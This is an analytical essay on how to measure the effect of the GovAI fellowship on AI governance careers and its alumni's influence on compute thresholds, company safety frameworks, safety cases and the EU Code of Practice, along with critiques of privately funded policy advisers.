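A fellowship as selective as GovAI's should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, because the qualities it selects for also help people get jobs in AI governance. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People who were that determined would probably have looked for another way into the field, though some would have failed.

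If GovAI uses its new database of alumni careers to look for applicants who resemble its most successful alumni, its placement rate will probably rise, but it may also admit more people who didn't need its help. A candidate with a 90% chance of getting a job without GovAI improves the placement rate more than one whose chance GovAI would raise from 10% to 50%, although the second gains far more.

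Funders can encourage this by paying for placements. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call for organisations that help people move into high-impact careers, which drew 474 applications. For many grants, including some to fellowships, the funder considered how many career changes the money would cause. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but warned that such numbers were early and uncertain. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the career changes would have happened without the grant. The funder also found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results, and is considering clearer standards.

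Surveys have a different bias, because people who got good jobs and enjoyed the programme are more likely to reply. An analysis of a later MATS survey, with 123 respondents, therefore treats the results as an upper limit. Increased skill was the most commonly mentioned benefit, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference received 75 between them. This suggests that fellowships help partly by giving people an advantage over other candidates, which doesn't necessarily enlarge the field.

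Several programmes can also claim the same career, as ERA and GovAI can with Claire Dennis's. A funder who supports both and adds up the alumni they report will count her twice. About a fifth of the GovAI alumni in Clay's data could be counted more than once in this way.

### A worked example with 81 fellows

Suppose that 60% of a cohort of 81, or about 49 people, have a longer-term job in AI governance after a year. GovAI's effect depends on how many of the cohort would have had such a job anyway. If 60% would have, GovAI added nobody. If 45% would have, it added about 12 people, and if 20% would have, it added about 32.

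The calculation changes if the programme mainly helped people start these jobs sooner, as the alumni survey suggests. If all 49 would otherwise have reached the same jobs a year later, the programme added 49 years of work, even though a comparison after one year would show 49 extra people and a comparison after two years would show none. If people typically stay in the field for ten years, that is equivalent to about five whole careers. If the important decisions about AI will be made in the next four years, it is equivalent to about 12 people working throughout that period.

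The value of an extra year also depends on which year it is. Someone who joined the British government in the autumn of 2023 instead of the autumn of 2024 was there for the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI. Funders who expect sudden demand for advice therefore have good reason to value a programme that gets people into their careers sooner, even if it adds few people in the long run.

Displacement reduces the total. If a think tank has one vacancy and hires a GovAI graduate over an equally good candidate, the graduate's career has changed but the think tank has the same number of staff. The number of people added to the field is then:

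fellows × (share placed − share who would have been placed anyway) × (1 − share who displaced an equally good candidate)

| Would have entered anyway | Added, with no displacement | Added, if half displaced someone | Added, if nine in ten did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 20% | 32 | 16 | 3 |

Nobody has measured the displaced share. It is probably high for junior research posts, which attract many capable applicants, and low for jobs that need a rare combination of skills. It should be lowest for people who start organisations, because they don't take an existing job. The formula also leaves out some benefits. If a GovAI graduate does the job 20% better than the runner-up would have, ten such hires are worth about two extra people. A displaced candidate may find other useful work in the field, and employers who trust GovAI's selection can spend less time screening applicants.

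The example also treats all careers as equally important. If one fellow in a cohort does more than the rest combined, the programme's effect depends mostly on what it did for that person. Such people might be the most likely to succeed without help, but an extra year or a better choice of subject could also matter more for them than for anyone else.

### What happened when other programmes looked harder

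BlueDot Impact, the education charity that Jamie Bernardi co-founded, has tried to distinguish the people who entered AI safety because of its work from those it only helped. In 2022 it offered places on an online AI alignment course to 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that 123 did two years later, an increase of 105.

BlueDot then checked the original applications. Of the 105, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. This reduced the headline figure from 123 people to about 20. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £1,200 for each person now in the field, but about £7,500 for each person it had probably added.

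Even the lower number is uncertain. ChatGPT came out later that year and drew many people to AI safety who had never taken a course, so some of the 20 might have changed direction anyway. Some of the 85 might also have given up without help, since many people never carry out their career plans. But asking applicants about their plans before they start takes little effort, and GovAI could do something similar with its application forms.

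AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, paid an outside group, Arb Research, to assess it. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tracked 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety only after attending, not counting their camp projects. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, it counted eight participants (7.9% of the total) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

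The survey gave a much wider range. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal. But only about a tenth of all participants replied, and if the camp changed nobody else's career, the share would be 1.6%. Arb Research settled on 5–10%, at a cost of very roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. One of Arb's co-founders was among the alumni who called the camp pivotal, so the assessment was not entirely independent. Still, the lead assessor had expected to find hardly any real changes of direction and was surprised by the number of clear cases.

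Neither result can be transferred to GovAI. BlueDot accepted about three-quarters of its applicants, and AI Safety Camp mainly introduces people to technical research, whereas GovAI is far more selective and pays people to work full-time. Its fellows may be more likely to succeed without help, but three months of supervised work could also change a career more than a part-time course. The two studies do show that the people a programme adds can be a small fraction of those it can list, so it would not be unusual if GovAI's true effect were closer to 12 people than to 32.

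### Comparing people on either side of the line

A better test would compare the fellows who only just got in with the finalists who only just missed out. Applicants with nearly the same score should be similar in ability and motivation, so if their careers then diverge sharply, the fellowship is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. GovAI would have to do the following:

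1. Keep the scores that it used to make its decisions, and note where the line fell.
2. Decide in advance what to measure, such as whether someone has a job in AI governance 18 months later.
3. Look up both groups, ideally using someone who doesn't know who was admitted.
4. Check whether outcomes jump at the line by more than the gradual rise one would expect as scores improve.

The test assumes that small differences in score near the line are mostly noise, and some evidence supports this. MATS (2026) compared information from applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In three cohorts, this information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do. These figures cover only people whom MATS had admitted, so they probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from very weak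 ones. But luck evidently plays a large part for people close to the line.

GovAI's main problem would be its small sample. Suppose it compared 40 fellows just above the selection cutoff with 40 finalists just below it, and found that 60% of the fellows and 45% of the finalists had jobs in the field. That 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points, so it could easily be chance. A 40-point gap would be well outside that margin. To detect a 15-point effect reliably, GovAI would need about 170 people in each group, roughly as many as all the fellows it has reported since 2019. It could reach that number sooner by pooling its results with ERA, IAPS and similar programmes.

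The method also measures the effect only on borderline candidates. A funder needs this estimate to decide whether to pay for 100 places instead of 80, but the method could miss a large effect on the best fellows.

A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. GovAI could choose most of a cohort as usual, then fill the last 20 places by lot from 40 finalists it considered equally good. Some applicants would find that unfair, and supervisors might object to working with someone they hadn't chosen. But if GovAI can't tell the 40 apart, choosing by lot is no more arbitrary than choosing by a fraction of a point on a work test.

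No AI governance fellowship appears to have published a comparison of either kind. The nearest example is from Leaf, a British organisation that helps talented teenagers think about how to do good with their careers. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, by Leaf's managing director, describes a 2023 residential programme that drew 755 applicants. Three months later, Leaf and an outside collaborator compared the people it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between the two groups.

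The results were "disappointing". Leaf found some evidence of positive change, but less than it had hoped for given the cost, and put residential programmes aside indefinitely. It has since concentrated on cheaper online courses, which it judges partly by participants' own reports. Three months is too soon to see much in a teenager's career, and the finding doesn't directly apply to graduates studying AI policy. But Leaf is a small organisation, and it still managed to run the test and act on the results.

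The ODI Fellowship may soon provide a closer comparison for government careers. It places early-career economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries, and Coefficient Giving is funding an effort to measure its long-term effect on both the fellows and the institutions they join. The statistics from AI fellowships all leave out whether the institution benefited from having the fellow.

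### Rejected applicants and employers

GovAI could learn something about its effect without a statistical model by finding out what became of the finalists it rejected. A 60% placement rate among those it admitted would be much less impressive if half of the rejected finalists were working in AI governance within a year than if a tenth were. The comparison would overstate GovAI's effect somewhat, since it presumably admitted the stronger candidates. Rejection may also discourage people, in which case part of the gap would come from harm to the rejected finalists. GovAI would need applicants' permission, or some other lawful basis, to use their applications for this, but much of the information about careers is public.

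Some of the rejected finalists would have gone to ERA, IAPS or another programme, so the study would measure how much better GovAI is than the next-best fellowship. A donor choosing between fellowships would want that comparison. But it could make fellowships in general look useless when they are merely interchangeable. If all of them closed at once, far more people might fail to enter the field.

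None of this addresses whether fellows displaced other candidates, which only employers can see. When a think tank or ministry hires a fellow, GovAI could ask it who came second, how close the decision was, and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty. It should ask soon after the hire, because managers may later convince themselves that the person they chose was irreplaceable. The answers would show which kinds of jobs are hard to fill, and so where another trained person would make the most difference.

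These methods suit the large recent cohorts better than the early ones, which matter most for judging the original bet. GovAI reported only 24 fellows for 2019, 2020 and 2022 together, too few for any statistical test. GovAI probably made more difference to each of them than it does to a fellow today, because there were fewer other ways into the field. MATS, for instance, did not run its first programme until the winter of 2021. But the first fellowship was already highly selective, so its fellows probably had good prospects elsewhere. GovAI could still look up the finalists it turned down in 2019 and 2020, as enough time has passed to see whether they reached the same ministries and companies without the fellowship.

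## Whether alumni changed decisions, and whether the changes lasted

A GovAI alumnus can hold an important post without changing any decisions, and the next government can reverse the changes an alumnus does make. People from GovAI worked on at least four policies where outsiders can partly check whether they changed decisions and whether the changes lasted: thresholds based on computing power, AI companies' safety frameworks, safety cases, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most of those people were on GovAI's staff at the time, so the four cases are better evidence about its research than about its training.

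The grades below apply to the claim that people from GovAI changed the decision. "Well supported" means the record shows what they did and that the decision-maker used it. "Plausible" means they had relevant ideas and access at the right time, but others could easily have produced the same result. "Unsupported" means nothing on record connects them to the decision, though they may still have had a part in it.

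### The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) contains many of the ideas. It argued that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models before one of them causes a disaster. Four of the 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage were by then at OpenAI, and Barnhart was at Google DeepMind. Others worked for Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note, not every author endorsed every claim. The authors thanked both Dafoe and Muehlhauser for feedback.

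"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) gave three reasons for special rules for the most capable AI models. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer may be unable to stop people misusing it after release, and it may spread quickly through theft or publication. The paper called for governments to help write safety standards, require companies to register and report their work, and have some means of enforcement. The options for enforcement ranged from voluntary certification to requiring a licence to release a model, or even to develop one. The paper said licences could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. It also warned that regulation might entrench the biggest companies, drive development abroad or give governments a power they could abuse.

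GovAI's evidence of the paper's influence is that it was cited in expert testimony to the House and Senate and in the interim international report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio gave the Senate testimony and chaired the report, so two of the three citations involve the same scientist, who would probably have warned Congress anyway. The citations show that people close to policymakers read the paper, but not that it changed anyone's decisions.

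### Training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly describes it as operations per second, which is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about six months to reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

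Regulators like training compute as a measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. More compute also tends to make models more capable, and a company that can afford a very large training run can usually afford to comply with some rules.

| | US executive order, October 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
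|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Legal effect | The company must report to the government | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Disclose training plans, measures to protect the model from theft, and results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour) | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
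| Late 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Still in the Act |

The American figure is ten times the European one. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers would go from the European figure to the American one in roughly 20 months.

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned a threshold of 10^26 operations in an appendix three months before President Biden signed the order. They offered it only as an example and said they had no definite recommendation. They suggested the threshold could fall automatically over time, because better algorithms would weaken a fixed one. The order allowed officials to revise the figure but didn't include an automatic reduction.

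The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) knew in December of only one model, GPT-4, that had definitely passed 10^25, and thought that two or three others might have. The next power of ten was therefore the obvious choice for anyone who wanted a round number that would exempt every existing model, including someone who had never read the appendix.

The best evidence suggests that RAND helped draft the order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, demanded an account of RAND's role. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the part containing the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter doesn't mention GovAI. Heim was still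 at GovAI when Biden signed the order, so his later job at RAND isn't evidence that he helped draft it.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, hardly needed GovAI to interest him in the subject. Anderljung and colleagues quote him calling for licences and for guardrails around the compute that companies use. Matheny and Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, had both worked at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a critical account of those ties, accepts that the ties don't prove CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. GovAI's recorded contact with the administration in 2023 was mostly meetings in Washington and answers to public consultations, which anyone can submit. GovAI's influence on the American threshold is plausible.

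Europe's threshold came out of a dispute over whether to regulate these models at all. The European Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful ones. Germany, France and Italy preferred self-regulation, after pressure from European developers including Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes the deal that negotiators reached that December. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as systemic, and the EU's AI Office could add others using criteria such as the number of business users. GovAI had shared research with European policymakers, but no evidence shows that it shaped this threshold, which was a tenth of the one in the 2023 paper.

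Heim and Koessler published their defence of thresholds after both governments had chosen them. One critic they answered was Sara Hooker, a computer scientist at the AI company Cohere. She had co-written the 2023 paper, but in July 2024 she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood what thresholds are for. They argued that a threshold should only pick out models for a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine most of the safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, similarly says that regulators should not use training compute alone. Researchers remain divided, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), and some still want to avoid compute thresholds altogether.

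Hooker's criticism looks stronger now than it did in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways a model can become more capable without a bigger training run. A developer can let it use more compute to answer each question, train it on the output of a larger model, or fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks), which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements after the main training run could help as much as multiplying its compute by five to 20. They still advised regulators to count only the main run, because later training used so little compute and happened so often. Under their advice, a developer would not have to report a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and then improved by the equivalent of five times the compute, even though it would perform like a model at the American threshold.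 Counting the later training, as the EU's law intends, would barely raise the total.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the European figure. Hacker thought it was too high and would miss models that deserved attention. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that it would cover far more companies than the EU expected. He co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in where the figure is set. Both critics could be right, because a crude measure can miss a small model that is dangerous and still burden the developer of a large one that is harmless.

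The American rule probably did little good or harm while it lasted. Almost a year after Biden signed the order, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached the rule's threshold of 10^26. But the threshold remained in use after the order ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says it had become a standard for additional scrutiny, and California used it in a law passed later that year.

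### Company safety frameworks after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks covering which risks they considered unacceptable and how they would avoid them. Anthropic and METR had already developed the idea, and the 2023 paper had called for fixed rules linking the results of a risk assessment to decisions about release. So by then GovAI was helping with an idea that companies and governments had already accepted.

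GovAI's researchers wrote a rubric for grading the frameworks and gave some of the companies feedback on theirs. In November 2024, ahead of the next summit in Paris, GovAI and AISI held a conference on how to carry out the Seoul promises. According to GovAI, 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended, and speakers presented 51 papers. This work was practical, because few people had tried to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or which test would detect it.

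It is much harder to tell whether any company changed its rules because of GovAI's advice. GovAI doesn't name the companies it advised or identify a passage that one of them rewrote, and a company can ask for comments and ignore them, so the advice's influence is plausible but unconfirmed. Dafoe's part in Google DeepMind's framework is well supported, but the company published the framework a few days before the summit, so GovAI's later feedback can't have shaped it.

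GovAI's researchers have since criticised some of what the companies wrote. In 2025 they studied policies that allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. If one company releases a model with poor protection against misuse, a second can argue that its own model adds little danger because criminals already have the first, and a third can then point to both. Each company may be right about its own release, but the result is three poorly protected models, and good safeguards on any one of them no longer help much. GovAI and the OECD also surveyed experts, who generally agreed that several parties should set the thresholds, whereas companies had mostly set their own.

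This supports the early funders' hope that experts would keep revising their views, because GovAI had helped companies with their frameworks and could have just praised them in 2025.

The frameworks have lasted, and they are no longer entirely voluntary. GovAI planned to spend part of 2026 studying how companies could comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. The California and New York laws followed within two years of the voluntary promises, although such promises can delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary.

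### Safety cases written with AISI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in several other dangerous industries already write them. In 2024 GovAI's researchers began working with AISI on how AI developers might write them too. One of their papers, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett and three GovAI colleagues, explains how to produce one. Another provides a template for arguing that a model is too poor at hacking to add much risk.

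Such an argument would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model will not significantly increase the harm from cyberattacks.
2. It lists the main ways in which attackers might use the model.
3. It tests the model on tasks that stand in for each kind of attack.
4. It explains why the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one.
5. Reviewers look for missing attacks, weak tests and unjustified steps.

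The fourth step is the main improvement on an ordinary test report. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough, and in a safety case the developer has to defend the assumption that they did.

The template was useful for only a short time, because it works only while models are bad at hacking. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a company with comparable agents could hardly argue that they were incapable of hacking. It would have to show that its safeguards prevent misuse, which is harder because someone may find a way around them the following week. Safety cases can also use that kind of argument, so the method is less outdated than the template.

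GovAI clearly had access to AISI, through Leung and its own secondees. There is good evidence that GovAI helped develop AISI's early work on safety cases, but an effect on decisions about real models is only plausible. Buhl and colleagues themselves said that more had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform such decisions. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has required managers to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. GovAI's papers or Dafoe may have contributed to this requirement, but engineers from aviation or nuclear power could just as easily have suggested it.

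### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it doesn't say in detail how. A company could read the Act as requiring a short memo or months of testing. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the missing detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the code and worked on companies' internal risk management, in a group led by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research service on which models the Act covers. Anderljung had led the 2023 paper, whose proposed standards overlap heavily with the code. Both cover testing for dangerous abilities, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring after release.

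The overlap doesn't show that the paper produced the code. Legislators had already written testing, risk reduction and incident reporting into the Act before Anderljung took up the post. That left the drafters to settle details such as how often a company must reassess a model and when it needs outside testers. These details determine much of what a law costs and how well it protects people. The drafters also had to consider comments from companies, governments, academics and campaigners, and the Commission had the final word.

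Anderljung's role is nonetheless the best evidence in any of the four cases. He held an official position drafting the code, which the Commission published in July 2025, so the claim that he helped shape it is well supported. GovAI has not said which passages he wrote or which arguments he won. If he had declined the post, another expert would have filled it, and might have written something very similar or conceded more of the details to the companies.

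Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, although Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the part on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the code has prevented any harm.

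### Whether people outlast policies

One argument for funding people is that they remain useful after a government abandons a policy. Policy changes in 2025 tested this. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. On 14 February the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration reorganised the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

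The British change was smaller than it sounded, because the AI Security Institute was already running tests on hacking and weapons, which fitted both its old and new names. In April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the British and American ministers responsible for the two institutes, had agreed that the institutes would work together on testing. Both ministers were out of office within a year, but Leung was still there to carry on the work and stayed for 19 months after the name change.

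People in this field tend to change jobs often. Leung was the Prime Minister's adviser when she spoke at a GovAI event in November 2025 on the two years since the Bletchley summit, but a year later she too had given up her full-time posts. Henry de Zoete, who attended the event as a former adviser to the Prime Minister, was by then helping to run AISI.

Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had all left OpenAI within about 15 months of its publication, though all three continued to work on AI safety or policy elsewhere. Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, moved into more practical work on biosecurity. People like these have kept their expertise much longer than their access to any particular decision-maker.

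Legislation has lasted longer than executive orders or the jobs of most people described here, many of whom have changed employers since negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold in December 2023. People do seem to outlast executive orders, which a new president can cancel in a day. Durability isn't always an advantage for a law, though. By 2025, GovAI's researchers were studying how regulation is affected when models improve by using more computation as they answer, while the EU's threshold was still based on training compute.

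In the United States, many of the people left government when the policy ended. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's leading AI advisers had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to industry. These advisers were not, as a group, GovAI alumni. CAISI, the institute they left behind, survived on a small budget. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for it, the same ceiling an earlier bill had set for its predecessor. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

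Then the administration changed its mind about oversight. In *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*, Schwartz and Palazzolo report that officials told OpenAI, Anthropic and others about a planned order under which government agencies would examine advanced models. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, says that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop the order, and that he later issued a weaker version. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, explains that the June order makes early government access voluntary. But the Commerce Department used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing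 system in practice.

Licensing was the strictest proposal in the 2023 paper, and an administration that had revoked Biden's much milder reporting rule came close to adopting it. This could be because the ideas were already available when officials needed them, or because any government alarmed by a new model's hacking ability would want to see the next one before release. No GovAI alumnus is known to have helped design the arrangements, although one whom GovAI has not named could have been involved.

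The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, points out that the order doesn't specify how two of the agencies responsible for testing will find the staff after cuts that removed decades of cybersecurity expertise. GovAI's first Washington fellows finished their three-month fellowships only a few months before Trump signed the order.

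## Objections to a privately funded network of advisers

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Such fellowships can give offices AI expertise they can't hire themselves. The story was mainly about the Horizon Institute, which Zwetsloot co-founded, not GovAI. But both organisations have the same largest known funder, so the objection to private funding applies to both.

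### A few donors and many advisers

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping majority leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees that help write rules on AI. Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

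A donor who mostly funds people worried about catastrophe will get advisers who are sincerely worried about catastrophe, which can be a problem even if the donor never tells them what to say.

Suppose an official asks five advisers who are each right 70% of the time and follows the majority. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all learned the subject from the same people and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser, but the official will feel much more confident than if she had asked only one.

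Horizon points to its rule against taking policy positions or accepting money tied to them. Offices also choose their own fellows and can ignore their advice. These safeguards are a good reply to the claim that Open Philanthropy was dictating bills, but a weaker one to the worry about selection, since a donor can influence the advice governments get by deciding which training programmes to support.

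The roadmap for AI policy that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 is more informative. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that it drew headlines for its focus on innovation, although one section dealt with safeguards. If the fellows had captured these senators' offices, they achieved little. They may have prevented an even more permissive plan, but that is not what the critics in Politico feared.

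The fellows also competed with industry lobbyists for influence. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, about seven times Horizon's average yearly grant income. Spending is an imperfect measure of influence, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists have to ask for meetings. Still, without the fellows, those offices would probably have relied more on experts from the companies they were trying to regulate.

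Governments have since become important funders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, estimates that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere joined what had been "a one-donor field". The objection is therefore strongest for the years before 2023, when many of the people governments later consulted were still in training. But this public money doesn't reduce GovAI's dependence on its own donors.

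### Conflicts of interest in London

In Britain, critics focused on the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented an investigation of the taskforce's advisers by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI in 2017 when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to effective altruism.

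Other ties were to technology companies. An investment firm co-founded by Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, had raised money from two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016. Byline Times grouped all these ties under effective altruism and private interests, but a grant from a foundation worried about AI and an investment by the head of an AI company create opposing incentives. None of the four men is a known GovAI alumnus.

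In its first progress report, the taskforce said that all appointees would follow its department's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs people may take after they leave. When The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, the department didn't answer, so the public had no way to tell whether it had handled every conflict properly.

Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* made a broader accusation, quoting an anonymous Cabinet Office source who described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres such as FHI and Cambridge's CSER. Novara is openly partisan, but the description has some basis. GovAI, which grew up inside FHI, seconded Anderljung to the Cabinet Office in 2022. Ministries use secondments because they want people to move in and out, so a secondment is objectionable mainly if outsiders can't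 see who paid for it or what the person worked on.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Critics also say the network's research is too narrow because it studies how AI might kill millions of people one day and neglects the discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions that AI already contributes to. The most detailed academic account of how such a network sustains itself is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies technology and society, and her colleagues. They examined four of the AI safety community's activities (career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions) to understand its "epistemic culture", meaning the shared values and habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

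Ahmed and colleagues found that the same activities both produced ideas and recruited people. In their composite example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends her evenings reading safety papers posted there. They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one community. Its members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas will keep reaching decision-makers.

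A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. GovAI's system of references and introductions has some of the same features. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

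In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained why she began the study in 2022. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was then giving large sums to the field, and some computer science professors who took the money thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the funder's ideology. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said that effective altruist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views might otherwise have been heard.

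Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel groups such as the AI ethics community out of their study, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than its rivals. Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics tend to work with people from their own community. A study of forums and prize competitions also can't establish what GovAI's alumni advised once they worked in a ministry.

Frazier thinks the charge of insularity is overstated. He points out that the community includes people from many countries and disciplines, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. But he also defines its members by their shared fears about AI. The critics dispute the expectation of a catastrophe, which people from different countries and disciplines can share.

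GovAI's research has become more varied. Of the 28 publications it lists for 2025, six are mainly about work, public opinion, the cost of data centres or sharing AI's benefits between countries. One estimates that language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done by workers at the average American company, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their software. In another, a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks. A third gathered more than 200 surveys of attitudes to AI. A fourth found that a 100-megawatt data centre costs about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

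This answers only part of the objection. Most of GovAI's critics weren't asking for economic research, and none of the 28 titles mentions discrimination or surveillance. The data centre study covers costs to the owner but leaves out effects on the neighbours. The work on jobs also depends heavily on one researcher, Sam Manning, who co-wrote both papers on work and most of the short articles on the subject.

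But GovAI doesn't have to cover everything. A group that studies biological weapons doesn't harm one that studies biased hiring software unless they compete for the same money or the same minister's attention. Metcalf thinks that most AI research is already practical and grounded but lacks money, attention and a common voice. That criticism applies more to how donors divide their money than to how GovAI uses its share.

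The line between future and present harms has also moved. In 2025 GovAI's researchers helped survey specialists and forecasters on when language models would reach certain abilities relevant to biological weapons. The models had already reached some that the experts didn't expect until after 2030. People who worked on those dangers in 2018 could be accused of neglecting present harms, but that accusation is much harder to make now.

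### When the association becomes a liability

Attacks on effective altruism from the American right and the AI industry have grown since 2025. In October of that year David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Several of Anthropic's founders had ties to the movement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* said that Horizon's links to the movement "run deep". The article acknowledged that national security hawks tend to share effective altruists' support for controls on chip exports, so a fellow who favours such controls may not have got the idea from a donor.

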